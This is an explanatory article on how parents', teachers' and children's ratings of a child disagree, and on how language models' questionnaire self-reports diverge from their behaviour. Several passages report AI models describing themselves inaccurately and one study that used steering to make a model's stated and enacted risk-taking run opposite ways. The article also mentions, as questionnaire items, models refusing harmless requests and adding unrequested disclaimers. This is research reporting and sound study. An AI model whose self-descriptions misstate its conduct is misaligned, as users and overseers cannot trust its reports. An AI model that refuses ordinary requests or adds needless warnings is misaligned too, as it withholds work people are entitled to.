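# Disagreement between informants, self-reports and observed behaviour, in children and in language models

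## Who reports on a child or a model, and how agreement is measured

In psychological assessment, an informant is anyone who rates a person. For a child, the usual informants are a parent, a teacher and the child, and they often disagree. Psychologists call a difference between two informants' ratings of the same individual on the same characteristic an informant discrepancy. *Integrating multi-informant reports of youth mental health* (Charamut, Racz and colleagues, 2022) reports that evidence of such discrepancies goes back to the 1950s and that the literature now exceeds 400 published studies. Researchers have since found a related problem in language models. A model that fills in a questionnaire about its own tendencies may then behave in ways its answers do not predict.

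Suppose a mother, a teacher and a twelve-year-old boy each score two statements about the boy, from 0 (not true) to 2 (very true). The mother gives 2 for "argues a lot" and 0 for "restless". The teacher gives 0 for both. The boy gives himself 1 for arguing and 2 for restlessness. These made-up scores follow the pattern reported in *Diverging perspectives on emerging mental health symptoms*, an analysis of a large American study that follows children into adolescence. Caregivers scored arguing higher than teachers did, and young people scored their own restlessness higher than either adult did. A psychologist cannot tell from the three forms whether the boy argues only at home, whether he also argues at school and the teacher has missed it, or whether his mother has a low threshold for what counts as arguing.

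A model can describe itself as cautious and then gamble in a card game. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, deliberately produced this kind of mismatch in four models. They added one numerical pattern to a model's internal activity to shift its questionnaire answers, and another to shift its choices in risk-taking games. When they applied the two patterns in opposing directions, reported and enacted risk also went in opposite directions in 69 to 89% of the combinations. Mismatches also occur in unaltered models, though a well-documented one runs the other way. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, found that Meta's Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while people who read its replies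 rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average (a standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores spread).

### What each informant sees

Informants differ in where they see a child and in whether they are reporting on themselves or on someone else. Charamut and colleagues call these context and perspective. A parent sees the child at home, over years, but sees less of an adolescent among friends. A teacher sees the child in class with two or three dozen others of the same age, so has a standard of comparison that many parents lack. The child is present in every setting and is the only one with direct access to worries that never show. But young children cannot fill in a form about themselves, so self-reports usually begin at about age eleven.

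An outside observer barely knows the child, which can be an advantage. Charamut and colleagues had adolescents spend 20 minutes in staged social situations with young-looking research staff who played unfamiliar peers. Observers who had never met the adolescents then watched the recordings and filled in the same surveys as the adolescents and their parents. These observers were deliberately untrained because they stood in for ordinary strangers. In other studies, researchers train observers to record defined acts, such as each time a child leaves a seat. A behavioural task removes almost all of the observer's opinion, because every child faces the same standard situation and is scored on what they do in it.

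The informants on a model are the model itself, people who rate its replies, and other models that rate them, called LLM judges (LLM stands for large language model). Contreras used all three. The 25 models wrote 2,500 replies to everyday requests. 151 people rated 300 of the replies, and three judge models rated all the replies, except that no judge rated a model from its own developer. Each person read only six replies, plus one used to check the rater's accuracy, so none knew a model nearly as well as a parent knows a child.

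### The rating forms

The Child Behavior Checklist is a form for parents, with companion forms for teachers and adolescents. The parent version in *Predicting delinquent behavior in young adults with a childhood diagnosis of ADHD* has 120 items and the teacher version 118. The informant scores each item 0 if it is not true of the child, 1 if it is somewhat or sometimes true, and 2 if it is very or often true. One item, paraphrased, is that the child gets into a lot of fights. Most items count towards a broad score for either externalising problems, which are visible, such as aggression, or internalising problems, which are inward, such as anxiety and low mood.

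The parent and teacher versions share some items but not all, so two informants who complete the same scale answer slightly different questions. For externalising problems, *Parent-teacher discrepancies in externalizing behavior predicting social skills development in middle childhood* gives 33 items for parents and 34 for teachers. Only parents rate disobedience at home, and only teachers rate disruption of the class. Researchers who want a strict comparison can use only the items that both forms share, as *Cross-informant ratings on emotional and behavioral problems in Nepali adolescents* did when it compared teachers and adolescents on 90 common items.

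The Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire is much shorter, with 25 items, also scored from 0 to 2, and versions for parents, teachers and young people. One item is about whether the child finds it hard to keep still. Ten items describe strengths, such as sharing with other children. Twenty of the 25 add up to a total difficulties score between 0 and 40, and the meaning of that total depends on who gave it. *The validity, reliability and normative scores* (Du, Kou and Coghill, 2008) sets separate cut-offs for parents, teachers and young people in Shanghai, aiming each time to put roughly the most extreme tenth of children in the "abnormal" band. A total of 17 is abnormal from a parent but borderline from a teacher.

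The Big Five Inventory is the form researchers most often borrow for language models. It describes personality instead of problems. Respondents rate their agreement with 44 endings to the phrase "I see myself as someone who" on a five-point scale; one ending, roughly, is that the person talks a lot. The answers give scores for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood). Each is meant as a trait, a lasting disposition that shows in many situations, though not all psychologists define a trait that way. Since nobody designed the inventory for chatbots, Contreras wrote 300 new items about things chatbots do, such as turning down harmless requests or adding disclaimers the user did not ask for.

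### Two meanings of agreement

Suppose the parents of five children complete the Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire, and two teachers who know all five children, Ms Hall and Mr Reed, do the same. These are invented total difficulties scores:

| Child | Parent | Ms Hall | Mr Reed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 20 |
| B | 11 | 5 | 8 |
| C | 14 | 8 | 11 |
| D | 17 | 11 | 14 |
| E | 20 | 14 | 17 |
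| Average | 14 | 8 | 14 |
| Correlation with parent | | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Ms Hall ranks the children in the same order as the parents do but scores every child six points lower, so her rank-order agreement with the parents is perfect and her mean-level agreement is poor. Mr Reed's average score is the same as the parents', so his mean-level agreement is perfect, but the child he finds most difficult is the one the parents find easiest.

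The correlation coefficient, r, registers only the ordering and relative spacing of the scores. To compute it, take each child's distance from the average on one informant's form, multiply it by the same child's distance on the other informant's form, and add up the products. Then divide by a term that keeps the result between −1 and 1:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The parents' distances from their average are −6, −3, 0, 3 and 6. Ms Hall's are the same, so the products sum to 90, the divisor is also 90, and r is 1. Mr Reed's distances are 6, −6, −3, 0 and 3. The products are −36, 18, 0, 0 and 18, which sum to zero, so r is 0. The formula first subtracts each informant's own average, so a constant difference in severity between informants doesn't affect r.

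The difference matters in a clinic. Under the Shanghai cut-offs, the parents' scores place D and E in the abnormal band. Ms Hall's scores place nobody there, despite her correlation of 1, and Mr Reed's place only A there. A cross-informant correlation is the correlation across many individuals between two informants' ratings of the same characteristic. It therefore measures whether informants pick out the same children as having more problems, but not whether they would refer the same children for help. Charamut and colleagues put the average correlation at 0.28 for informants rating the same child or adolescent, so a child one standard deviation above average on one form tends to be only about a quarter of a standard deviation above average on the other.

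### Reliability

Any score is partly due to chance. A tired parent might tick 1 for an item that they would have rated 2 a day later. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is not due to such random error. Researchers estimate it by giving the form to the same informant twice, or by calculating Cronbach's alpha, which is based on how closely the items within one scale correlate.

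Random error in one form correlates with scores on another only by chance, so low reliability limits how much agreement two forms can show. The highest correlation to expect between two scores is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For hyperactivity and inattention, Du and colleagues obtained an alpha of 0.76 from parents and 0.82 from teachers, which gives a maximum of 0.79. For problems with other children, the alphas were 0.30 and 0.48, which lowers the maximum to 0.38. A correlation of 0.3 would therefore be modest on the hyperactivity scale but close to the maximum on the peer scale. These maximums are rough because each scale has only five items and alpha counts real variety among items as error. "Corrected" correlations, which researchers obtain by dividing the observed correlation by the maximum, are rough for the same reasons.

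Informants can disagree even when each one is reliable. If two trained observers watch the same recording and count different numbers of outbursts, at least one of them has made a mistake. But a parent and a teacher see the child in different settings, so each could give the same answers every week and still disagree with the other.

### How a model answers a questionnaire or performs a task

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Given some text, called the prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks something other than the most likely option, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A model with only this training, called a base model, continues whatever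 text it receives. To make it an assistant, the developer trains it further on example conversations and on judgments of which replies are better, until it answers questions and follows instructions. This post-training also affects how the model answers questions about itself.

Researchers give a model a questionnaire by putting each item into a prompt. Contreras told the models that they would read a statement with no correct or incorrect answer, showed the statement, asked how well it described their typical behaviour, and required a single whole number from 1 to 5. Each item was asked 30 times and the answers were averaged to give the model's score. Every repetition was in a new conversation, so the model had no record of its earlier answers, whereas a person would remember them. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, also questioned base models, which do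 not reliably follow instructions, so they ended the prompt with "My rating is" for the model to complete. They collected 27 answers per item by asking it three times under each combination of three general instructions and three temperatures. Kocielnik and colleagues used a third method, recording the probabilities that a model assigned to the possible answers instead of sampling answers.

Models receive behavioural tasks in the same way. Han and colleagues used a version of the Columbia Card Task in which the prompt describes 32 face-down cards. Good cards earn points, and a bad card loses points and ends the game. The model states how many cards it would turn over, and a higher number counts as more risk-taking. The Balloon Analogue Risk Task follows the same logic but replaces the cards with pumps of a balloon that may burst.

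For a child, filling in a form and playing a game are plainly different activities, but for a model both can consist of printing one number after a short text. Self-report then differs from behaviour in whether the model is asked for a description or a decision. The card task is therefore a limited sample of behaviour. Contreras came closer to ordinary use by collecting full replies to casual requests, such as requests for restaurant recommendations, but raters had to score them.

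Researchers must also choose how closely to tie the question to the task. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, contrast a broad item, on whether the respondent is a cautious person, with a narrow one, on whether the respondent intends to turn cards carefully in this game. They also gave the questionnaire and the task both in one conversation, where the model's earlier answers remain part of the prompt, and in separate conversations.

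### What the correlation runs across

The meaning of a correlation depends on the cases it is calculated across. In research on children, each case is nearly always one child. Du and colleagues had complete parent and teacher forms for 1,965 children. A correlation across that sample shows whether the children with high scores from parents also have high scores from teachers, but not whether a parent and a teacher would both notice a change in one child between autumn and spring.

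Studies of language models vary more. Contreras correlated scores across 25 models, which suits someone choosing between models who wants to know whether those that describe themselves as guarded hold back more than the others. Kocielnik and colleagues studied eleven models and computed a correlation within each one, across about 54 conditions that varied the temperature, the random seed, the general instructions and the version of the questionnaire. This tests whether a single model's behaviour shifts when its self-description shifts.

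Self-reports can predict differences in behaviour between models even when they don't predict changes within each model. For example, one model might rate its own appetite for risk at about 2 out of 5 and turn over about 8 cards, while another rates itself at about 4 and turns over about 20. The model with the higher self-rating takes more risk, but within each model, small changes in self-rating from one condition to the next may be unrelated to small changes in the number of cards. The reverse can also happen, if each model's behaviour follows its self-rating but the models use the rating scale differently.

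Models can also be compared across training stages to see whether training that changes a model's self-description changes its behaviour to match. Han and colleagues gave questionnaires to six base models and to the post-trained version of each, but gave the behavioural tasks only to post-trained models. Their design can therefore show how self-reports differ between the stages, but not whether behaviour changed with them.

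A correlation is also less precise when it is based on fewer cases. The margin of error around a correlation near zero is about ±0.04 with 1,965 children and about ±0.4 with 25 models. The real uncertainty for the models is larger, because several of them come from the same developers and share training methods.

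## How closely parents, teachers and children agree

Most estimates of agreement come from meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies. Thomas Achenbach, Stephanie McConaughy and Catherine Howell published the standard early one in 1987, covering 119 studies from 1960 to 1986. The average correlation was 0.60 between informants in the same role, such as two parents, 0.28 between informants in different roles, such as a parent and a teacher, and 0.22 between children's ratings of themselves and other people's ratings of them.

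De Los Reyes, Augenstein and colleagues (2015), in *The validity of the multi-informant approach*, pooled 341 studies published between 1989 and 2014. The average correlation was again 0.28 overall, with 0.30 for externalising problems and 0.25 for internalising ones. The publication periods do not overlap, so shared studies cannot explain the similarity to the 1987 result. Carneiro, Soares and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Analysis on Parent–Teacher Agreement on Preschoolers’ Emotional and Behavioural Problems*, also found 0.28 across 23 studies of 9,854 preschool children. De Los Reyes, Tyrell and colleagues (2022), in *Conceptual, methodological, and measurement factors that disqualify use of measurement invariance techniques*, report similarly modest agreement for autism symptoms, parenting and social competence.

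A stable average can still be a poor guide to what the next study will find. *Cross-Informant Agreement and Discrepancies in ADHD Assessment During Adolescence* (Giannakopoulos and Prassou, 2026) pooled ratings of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in people aged 10 to 19. Caregivers' and adolescents' ratings of inattention had an average correlation of 0.33 across seven studies, but the estimated plausible range for a new study of the same kind was −0.07 to 0.64. Excluding the studies with the most serious methodological problems left four studies and lowered the average to 0.24. For caregivers and teachers, there were only four studies, with an average correlation of 0.29 and a margin of error that included zero.

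### What a correlation of 0.28 means

If scores follow a normal distribution and parents' and teachers' ratings correlate at 0.28, about 21 in every 100 children in the teachers' top tenth for problems are also in the parents' top tenth. That is about twice the 10 in 100 expected if the ratings were unrelated, but the parents' top tenth still leaves out nearly four in five of these children.

Another way to read a correlation is to draw two children at random and ask whether both informants put the same one higher. At 0.28 they do so 59% of the time, against 50% for unrelated ratings. The same calculations for other correlations give:

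| Correlation | Of 100 children in one informant's top tenth, number also in the other's | Pairs of children whom both informants put in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50% |
| 0.28 | 21 | 59% |
| 0.40 | 27 | 63% |
| 0.60 | 39 | 70% |
| 0.80 | 56 | 80% |

The ratings of two informants in the same role correlate at 0.60 on average. Even at that level, most of the children in one informant's top tenth are missing from the other's. Two raters would name the same few children only if their ratings correlated much more strongly than psychologists usually find, even between two parents.

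Problem scores do not follow a normal distribution, because most children have few problems and a few have many. In *Parent–Teacher Agreement on Children's Problems in 21 Societies*, Rescorla, Bochicchio and colleagues (2014) set a threshold for children aged 6 to 11 at one standard deviation above the average, which about 16% of children exceed. Only about a third of the children above it on the parent's form were also above it on the teacher's form: 34% for externalising problems and 30% for internalising problems. A normal distribution would predict about 30% and 24% from the correlations in that study, so parents and teachers agreed slightly more about the highest-scoring children than that calculation implies.

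Percentage agreement makes the same data look much more reassuring. Parents and teachers put 77% of children on the same side of the externalising threshold and 75% on the same side of the internalising one. But if each informant flagged 16% of children at random, they would still agree on 73%, because most children would be below the threshold on both forms. A clinician who reads "77% agreement" should therefore ask how much of it comes from children whom neither informant flagged.

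Random error in the forms accounts for little of this disagreement. Rescorla and colleagues used the Child Behavior Checklist and its teacher version, whose broad scales have alphas of at least 0.90. If the only error were the kind that alpha measures, parent and teacher scores could still correlate at about 0.90.

### Pairs of informants

The overall average combines pairs that agree to different degrees. *Cross-Informant Agreement on the Child Behavior Checklist for Youths*, a meta-analysis of 169 studies that used the same family of forms, gives separate figures for each pair, with parents and young people agreeing most. They also agreed most in Du and colleagues' Shanghai sample, which completed the Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire, and in the largest cross-national comparisons. In *Cross-informant agreement between parent-reported and adolescent self-reported problems in 25 societies*,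 which covers 27,861 adolescents and their parents, the average correlation between their reports was 0.41. Rescorla and colleagues' average for parents and teachers was 0.26.

| Source | Parent and teacher | Parent and child | Teacher and child |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 meta-analysis | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Child Behavior Checklist meta-analysis | 0.18–0.35 | 0.33–0.40 | 0.19–0.32 |
| Cross-national comparisons | 0.26 | 0.41 | |
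| Du and colleagues, total difficulties | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Giannakopoulos and Prassou, ADHD symptoms | 0.27–0.29 | 0.32–0.33 | |

The 1987 figure for parents and children is well below the later ones, more likely because of the choice of instrument than because families have come to agree more. De Los Reyes and colleagues' average for parents and children on internalising problems, from much newer studies, is also 0.25. The two broad meta-analyses pooled many kinds of measure, and the 2015 one found that the method of measurement affected the correlation. The Checklist and the Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire, by contrast, ask parent and child largely the same questions on matching forms. Using that questionnaire with a nationally representative sample of 5,224 German adolescents and their parents, Keller, Langmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Patterns of agreement between children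 and parents in SDQ subscales*, found a correlation of 0.55 for total difficulties, about twice the textbook average.

However, matching questions cannot be the whole explanation. Rescorla and colleagues compared only the 90 items that the parent and teacher forms share, and parents' and teachers' total scores still correlated at only 0.29. They cite eight studies with the Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire in which the parent-teacher correlation averaged 0.44. Nobody has shown why agreement is higher on the shorter questionnaire.

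Agreement is highest between people who know the child in the same setting. *Interparental Agreement on Internalizing, Externalizing, and Total Behavior Problems* (2000), a meta-analysis of 60 studies, reports moderate correspondence between mothers and fathers on internalising problems and large correspondence on externalising ones. *Agreement between mothers’, fathers’, and teachers’ ratings of behavioural and emotional problems* reports that mothers and fathers of children aged three to five agreed with each other significantly better than either agreed with teachers, on every scale. Mothers agreed with teachers slightly better than fathers did, but only on conduct problems, hyperactivity and the total score.

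Two teachers of the same adolescent usually agree less well than two parents do. Giannakopoulos and Prassou cite a study of ADHD ratings by mathematics and English teachers with coefficients of 0.57 to 0.71, which measure the reliability of the teachers' averaged rating. The corresponding agreement between one teacher and another is roughly 0.40 to 0.55, close to the 0.35 to 0.51 from a second study in the same review. A secondary-school teacher may see an adolescent in only one subject, so two teachers share a setting less fully than two parents in one home do.

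### Kinds of problem

Informants usually agree better about externalising problems than about internalising ones. The 1987 meta-analysis also found this, according to De Los Reyes's *Strategic objectives for improving understanding of informant discrepancies in developmental psychopathology research*. The gap in the 2015 averages is small, 0.30 against 0.25, but it is larger between parents and teachers. For preschool children, Carneiro and colleagues' averages were 0.36 for externalising problems and 0.21 for internalising ones. For children and adolescents in 21 societies, Rescorla and colleagues' were 0.32 and 0.21. Their averages for individual scales ranged from 0.16 for thought problems, which cover rarer and odder symptoms, to 0.37 for attention problems.

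Between parents and their own children, the difference in agreement between emotional and conduct problems may be smaller, or absent. In the German sample, parent–child correlations were 0.46 for emotional problems and 0.45 for conduct problems. In Shanghai, parents and young people correlated at 0.42 on emotional symptoms and 0.39 on conduct, whereas parents and teachers correlated at 0.23 and 0.31. Low agreement about children's worries seems to reflect how little teachers know of them more than any difficulty in judging worry itself. The evidence is mixed, though. *Psychometric properties of the Brief Problem Monitor (BPM)* cites parent–child correlations of 0.22 for internalising problems and 0.31 for externalising ones on related forms. In Giannakopoulos and Prassou's review, informants agreed no better about hyperactivity, which is easy to see, than about inattention.

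Agreement on a single question can be quite different from agreement on the scale it belongs to. German parents' and adolescents' answers about whether the adolescent often fights correlated at only 0.10, but an index of how often their answers matched, adjusted for chance and for how rare the behaviour is, was 0.78. The two figures differ because nearly everyone answered that fighting was not a problem, so the answers usually matched, but when a parent did report fighting, the adolescent seldom reported it too. The correlation was 0.44 for being bullied and 0.48 for headaches, stomach aches and similar complaints, but 0.27 for having many worries.

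Keller and colleagues also grouped the families by their pattern of answers, which a single correlation cannot describe. On emotional problems, parent and child both reported few symptoms in 44% of families and both reported many in 10%. In another 15% they agreed on bodily complaints and little else. The child reported clearly more than the parent in 16% of families, and the parent clearly more than the child in 15%. The correlation was modest because most families broadly agreed but a sizeable minority did not. Few families disagreed in the same direction on all four problem scales. The child reported clearly more on every scale in only four of the 5,224 pairs.

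### Who reports more problems

Average scores also differ between informants. Adolescents tend to report more problems than their parents do, and parents tend to report more than teachers. The German adolescents gave themselves an average total of 9.6 out of 40, and their parents gave them 7.1. Adolescents' scores were also higher than parents' in almost all of the 25 societies, although the meta-analysis of 169 Checklist studies found a small average difference between parents and young people.

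In Rescorla and colleagues' data, the average total problem score was 21.1 out of a possible 180 from parents and 14.6 from teachers. Parents reported that 62% of children argue a lot at least sometimes, while teachers reported this for 30%. Of the 24 problems that both groups rated highest, poor schoolwork was the only one that teachers rated higher on average than parents did. Thailand was the only society where teachers' average total was higher than parents'.

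The same study also measured agreement across problems instead of across children. In each society, it averaged the ratings of each item over all the parents and over all the teachers, then correlated the two lists of 90 averages. The typical correlation was 0.77, so parents as a group and teachers as a group largely agree on which problems are common. A parent and a teacher rating the same child agreed much less about which problems that child had, with an average item-by-item correlation of only 0.23.

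### Countries and clinics

Average agreement between parents and teachers across all 17 scales ranged from 0.09 in Thailand to 0.49 in Denmark. By the calculation above, of every 100 children in the top group by parents' ratings, about 13 in Thailand and 32 in Denmark would also be in the top group by teachers' ratings. Agreement was also low in Singapore, Hong Kong, Turkey and China, at 0.15 to 0.18, and relatively high in Serbia (0.35) and Romania (0.36). The United States, where most of the earlier research took place, averaged 0.23.

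The ranking may not reflect cultural differences. When Rescorla and colleagues tested the highest society against the lowest, the second highest against the second lowest and so on, only the first five comparisons showed a significant difference. The test found no significant differences among the remaining eleven societies, whose averages were between 0.20 and 0.31. The samples also differed in age range, recruitment and whether they included children already referred for treatment. Leaving out referred children removes some of the highest scorers, which could lower a correlation. The Thai sample left them out, but so did the Romanian one, which had the second-highest agreement. Agreement between parents and adolescents varied by a similar amount across the 25 societies, from 0.17 to 0.58.

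Parents and children sometimes agree much more closely in clinic samples. *Psychological Symptoms in Children with Radioulnar Synostosis*, on children born with the two bones of the forearm joined, reports correlations between parent and child of 0.80 for total symptoms and 0.84 for anxiety. The sample was small and its scores varied widely. Wide variation tends to raise correlations, because parents' and children's reports are more likely to rank the children in the same order when the children differ a great deal than when most score close to zero. The paper also cites a pooled correlation of 0.42 for internalising problems in children with neurodevelopmental conditions, which is probably a better guide to clinics in general.

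Keller and colleagues cite Bergström and Baviskar's meta-analysis of the Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire, in which parents' and children's ratings on the separate scales correlated at 0.40 to 0.53 in clinical samples and 0.30 to 0.38 in the general population. Oddly, the correlation for the total score was lower in clinical samples (0.38) than in the general population (0.46). Carneiro and colleagues expected parents and teachers of preschoolers to agree better in clinical samples and found no difference, but only three of their 25 samples were clinical. Those three included 303 children in total, too few to rule out moderately better agreement in clinical samples.

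Agreement can also be high outside clinics. Giannakopoulos and Prassou describe a study of 500 adolescents in which parents' and teachers' forms led to the same classification in 94% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when informants agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.66. In other studies in their review, which compared diagnoses from caregivers and adolescents, kappa ranged from about 0 to 0.51.

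### Personality traits

The figures so far are for problems, which can come and go. Personality ratings bear more directly on traits, and two recent studies used the Big Five Inventory with adolescents. Zhong, Perlman and colleagues (2024), in *The Prospective Predictive Power of Parent-Reported Personality Traits and Facets*, compared the self-ratings of 442 American girls, aged 14 on average, with ratings by one parent, nearly always the mother. Blatný, Koutná and colleagues (2026), in *Student-teacher agreement on personality traits and social competencies*, compared the self-ratings of 296 Czech pupils, aged 12 at the start, with their class teachers' ratings every six months, and averaged the correlations over four rounds.

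| Trait | American girls and a parent | Czech girls and their teacher | Czech boys and their teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Neuroticism | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Openness | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Agreeableness | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

On every trait, parents agreed with their daughters more than teachers agreed with their pupils. The studies differ in country, age and recruitment, so the type of informant doesn't explain the whole gap. The American families had volunteered for a long project, and the researchers had excluded girls with a history of depression. The Czech figures come from only 28 teachers, who each rated about ten pupils, so one teacher's habits could affect many of the ratings.

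Extraversion, the most visible of the five traits, has the highest agreement in every column. The Czech figure probably understates the agreement, because the pupils' extraversion scale had a reliability of only 0.58. Even if teachers had rated without any error, the expected correlation would have been at most about 0.76. Low reliability doesn't explain why the correlation for neuroticism was close to zero, since reliability was above 0.70 for both pupils and teachers, which would have allowed a correlation of at least 0.70. Girls also rated themselves about a third of a standard deviation more neurotic than their teachers rated them. American parents' ratings of their daughters' neuroticism, by contrast, correlated at 0.49 with the girls' own ratings, and the two averages were identical.

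Similar average ratings can hide disagreement about individual children. Czech pupils and teachers gave almost exactly the same average rating for agreeableness, yet they barely agreed on which pupils were agreeable. Agreement also varied within a single trait. Under conscientiousness, ratings by American girls and their parents correlated at 0.59 on orderliness but at 0.30 on deliberateness, the tendency to think before acting, which is harder for parents to observe.

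Ratings of social skills show a similar pattern. Renk and Phares (2004) pooled 74 studies in *Cross-informant ratings of social competence in children and adolescents* and found lower agreement when one informant was the child than when both were other people. The Czech pupils agreed with teachers most clearly on cooperation and engagement (joining in with others). Blatný and colleagues also asked pupils and teachers how important each skill was, and in most rounds their answers were unrelated.

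## Whether agreement changes as children grow older

Many psychologists expect informants to agree better about a young child than about an adolescent. De Los Reyes lists this among the main findings of the 1987 meta-analysis. The average correlations were 0.51 for children and 0.41 for adolescents. The usual explanation is that parents spend more time with younger children and so see more of what they do.

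The two averages, 0.51 and 0.41, most likely pool several kinds of informant pair, including two parents, who agree at about 0.60. Cleridou, Patalay and Martin (2017), in *Does parent–child agreement vary based on presenting problems*, describe both as correlations between parents and children. But the same meta-analysis put the average for parents and children at 0.25, and an overall average can't be lower than the averages for both age groups. Van der Ende and Verhulst (2005), in *Informant, gender and age differences in ratings of adolescent problem behaviour*, report the age difference without linking it to a particular pair of informants.

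Pooling different pairs of informants could produce the age difference by itself. Suppose that informants in the same role always correlate at 0.60 and informants in different roles at 0.28, whatever the child's age. If 72% of the correlations for children come from same-role pairs, their average is 0.51. If only 41% of the correlations for adolescents come from same-role pairs, the average is 0.41, even though no type of pair agrees less about adolescents. Such a shift is plausible, because adolescents can fill in forms about themselves and younger children usually can't, and pairs that include the child had the lowest agreement in 1987. The claim that agreement falls with age therefore needs to be tested separately for each type of pair.

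The much larger 2015 meta-analysis gives the claim little support. Its summary lists the informant pair, the type of problem and the measurement method as influences on agreement, but not age.

### Parents and their children

The largest set of figures by age comes from child mental health services across the UK. Cleridou and colleagues analysed 16,754 records of young people aged 11 to 17, about 14,000 of which included the Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire from both parent and child. The correlations between the two were:

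| Age | Conduct problems | Emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| 12 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| 13 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| 14 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| 15 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| 17 | 0.62 | 0.52 |

Agreement on conduct problems barely changes with age, averaging 0.63 both at 11 to 14 and at 15 to 17. For emotional problems, the average falls from 0.58 to 0.52. This drop is small, but with so many families it is too large to be due to chance. If we draw two young people at random from the younger group, their parents' reports and their own reports rank them in the same order on emotional problems about 70% of the time. In the older group, the figure is 67%.

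The true decline in agreement could be somewhat larger, because records for older adolescents less often included a parent's form. Cleridou and colleagues found that young people with and without a parent's form gave themselves similar scores, so the missing families do not seem to differ in how severe the problems were. But parents who still fill in a form about a 17-year-old may be unusually involved and know their child better than parents who don't.

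Van der Ende and Verhulst studied 1,122 Dutch adolescents from the general population instead of from clinics. They collected ratings from parents, teachers and the adolescents themselves, and compared only the 89 items that all three forms share. Averaged over eight narrow scales, the correlation between parents and adolescents was 0.28 at ages 11 to 14 for both sexes. At ages 15 to 18 it was 0.31 for boys and 0.33 for girls. So parents and adolescents agreed about as much at the older ages, or slightly more.

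The averages conceal a difference between kinds of problem, which also appears in the pairs that include a teacher:

| Pair | Internalising, 11–14 | Internalising, 15–18 | Externalising, 11–14 | Externalising, 15–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent and boy | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Parent and girl | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Parent and teacher, boys | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Parent and teacher, girls | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
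| Teacher and boy | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Teacher and girl | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.43 |

Agreement on internalising problems is lower for the older group in five of the six rows, and agreement on externalising problems is higher in five of the six. Each correlation is based on roughly 180 to 290 adolescents, so most of the individual changes are within the margin of error. The same boys also appear in three of the rows and the same girls in the other three, so the rows are not independent. Still, the pattern does not fit well with a general loss of agreement during adolescence.

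Agreement between parents and children about which children have more problems stays roughly constant from age 11 to 18, apart from a slight weakening on emotional problems in the UK clinics. Neither study can compare adolescents with younger children, because neither has self-reports from before age 11.

### Pairs that include a teacher

Parents and teachers can both rate children of any age, so their agreement can be compared across a wider age range. Carneiro and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.28 for preschool children, and the 1987 meta-analysis, which covered children and adolescents, found 0.27. In the Dutch sample, the average over the eight narrow scales fell from 0.31 to 0.25 for boys and rose from 0.31 to 0.33 for girls. Parents and teachers may really agree less about which boys are anxious or low as the boys grow older, since the correlation on that scale dropped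 from 0.33 to 0.13, but this is one comparison picked out of many. Overall, parents and teachers seem to agree about as modestly on a four-year-old as on a sixteen-year-old.

Unlike the other studies, Blatný and colleagues' study of teachers and pupils used repeated ratings of the same individuals. Over four rounds, starting when the Czech pupils were about 12, agreement on personality did not change substantially. The correlation for girls' extraversion was 0.44 in the first round and 0.43 in the last. For boys' extraversion, it rose from 0.34 to 0.43, with a peak of 0.49 in between. Agreement on girls' neuroticism fell from 0.19 to zero.

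Agreement on some social skills rose instead. For girls' cooperation it rose at every round, from 0.19 to 0.39, and for their communication and responsibility it also rose by about 0.2. These rises are suggestive at best, because with 181 girls the margin of error on each figure is about ±0.14, and the study tested seven skills in two sexes. They could also reflect class teachers getting to know their pupils over the 18 months, rather than the pupils' age, as 57 of the pupils were in the first year of an academic secondary school when the study began.

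Blatný and colleagues cite two earlier studies of social skills with conflicting results. In one, agreement between teachers and pupils fell from age 7 to 11, and in the other it rose from grade 8 to 10. The safest conclusion is that agreement between teachers and pupils is stable over a year or two in early adolescence. It is still unclear whether agreement differs between seven-year-olds and fifteen-year-olds.

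The evidence is thinnest for mothers and fathers, because none of these studies reports their agreement with each other by age. Mothers filled in almost all of the Dutch parents' forms.

### Children too young for a questionnaire

Researchers can ask children under 11 about themselves if they adapt the method. In the Berkeley Puppet Interview, meant for ages four to eight, two hand puppets make opposite statements about themselves. For example, one says it has lots of friends and the other says it doesn't. The puppets then ask which of them the child is more like, and the child answers in words or by pointing. Trained coders score the answers from a recording. The puppets hold the child's attention and stand in for other children, so the child feels less judged by an adult.

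Even so, answering well is hard for a four-year-old, who must keep both statements in mind, hold back from just saying yes or no, and think about their own feelings. Chan, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Changes in Preschoolers’ Self-reported Psychological and Social Problems*, point out that these abilities develop quickly between ages four and five. For instance, children are typically about four and a half when they begin to understand that someone can hold a false belief. The researchers interviewed 123 American children at about age four and 89 of them again at about five, and also collected ratings from mothers and a second caregiver, usually the father.

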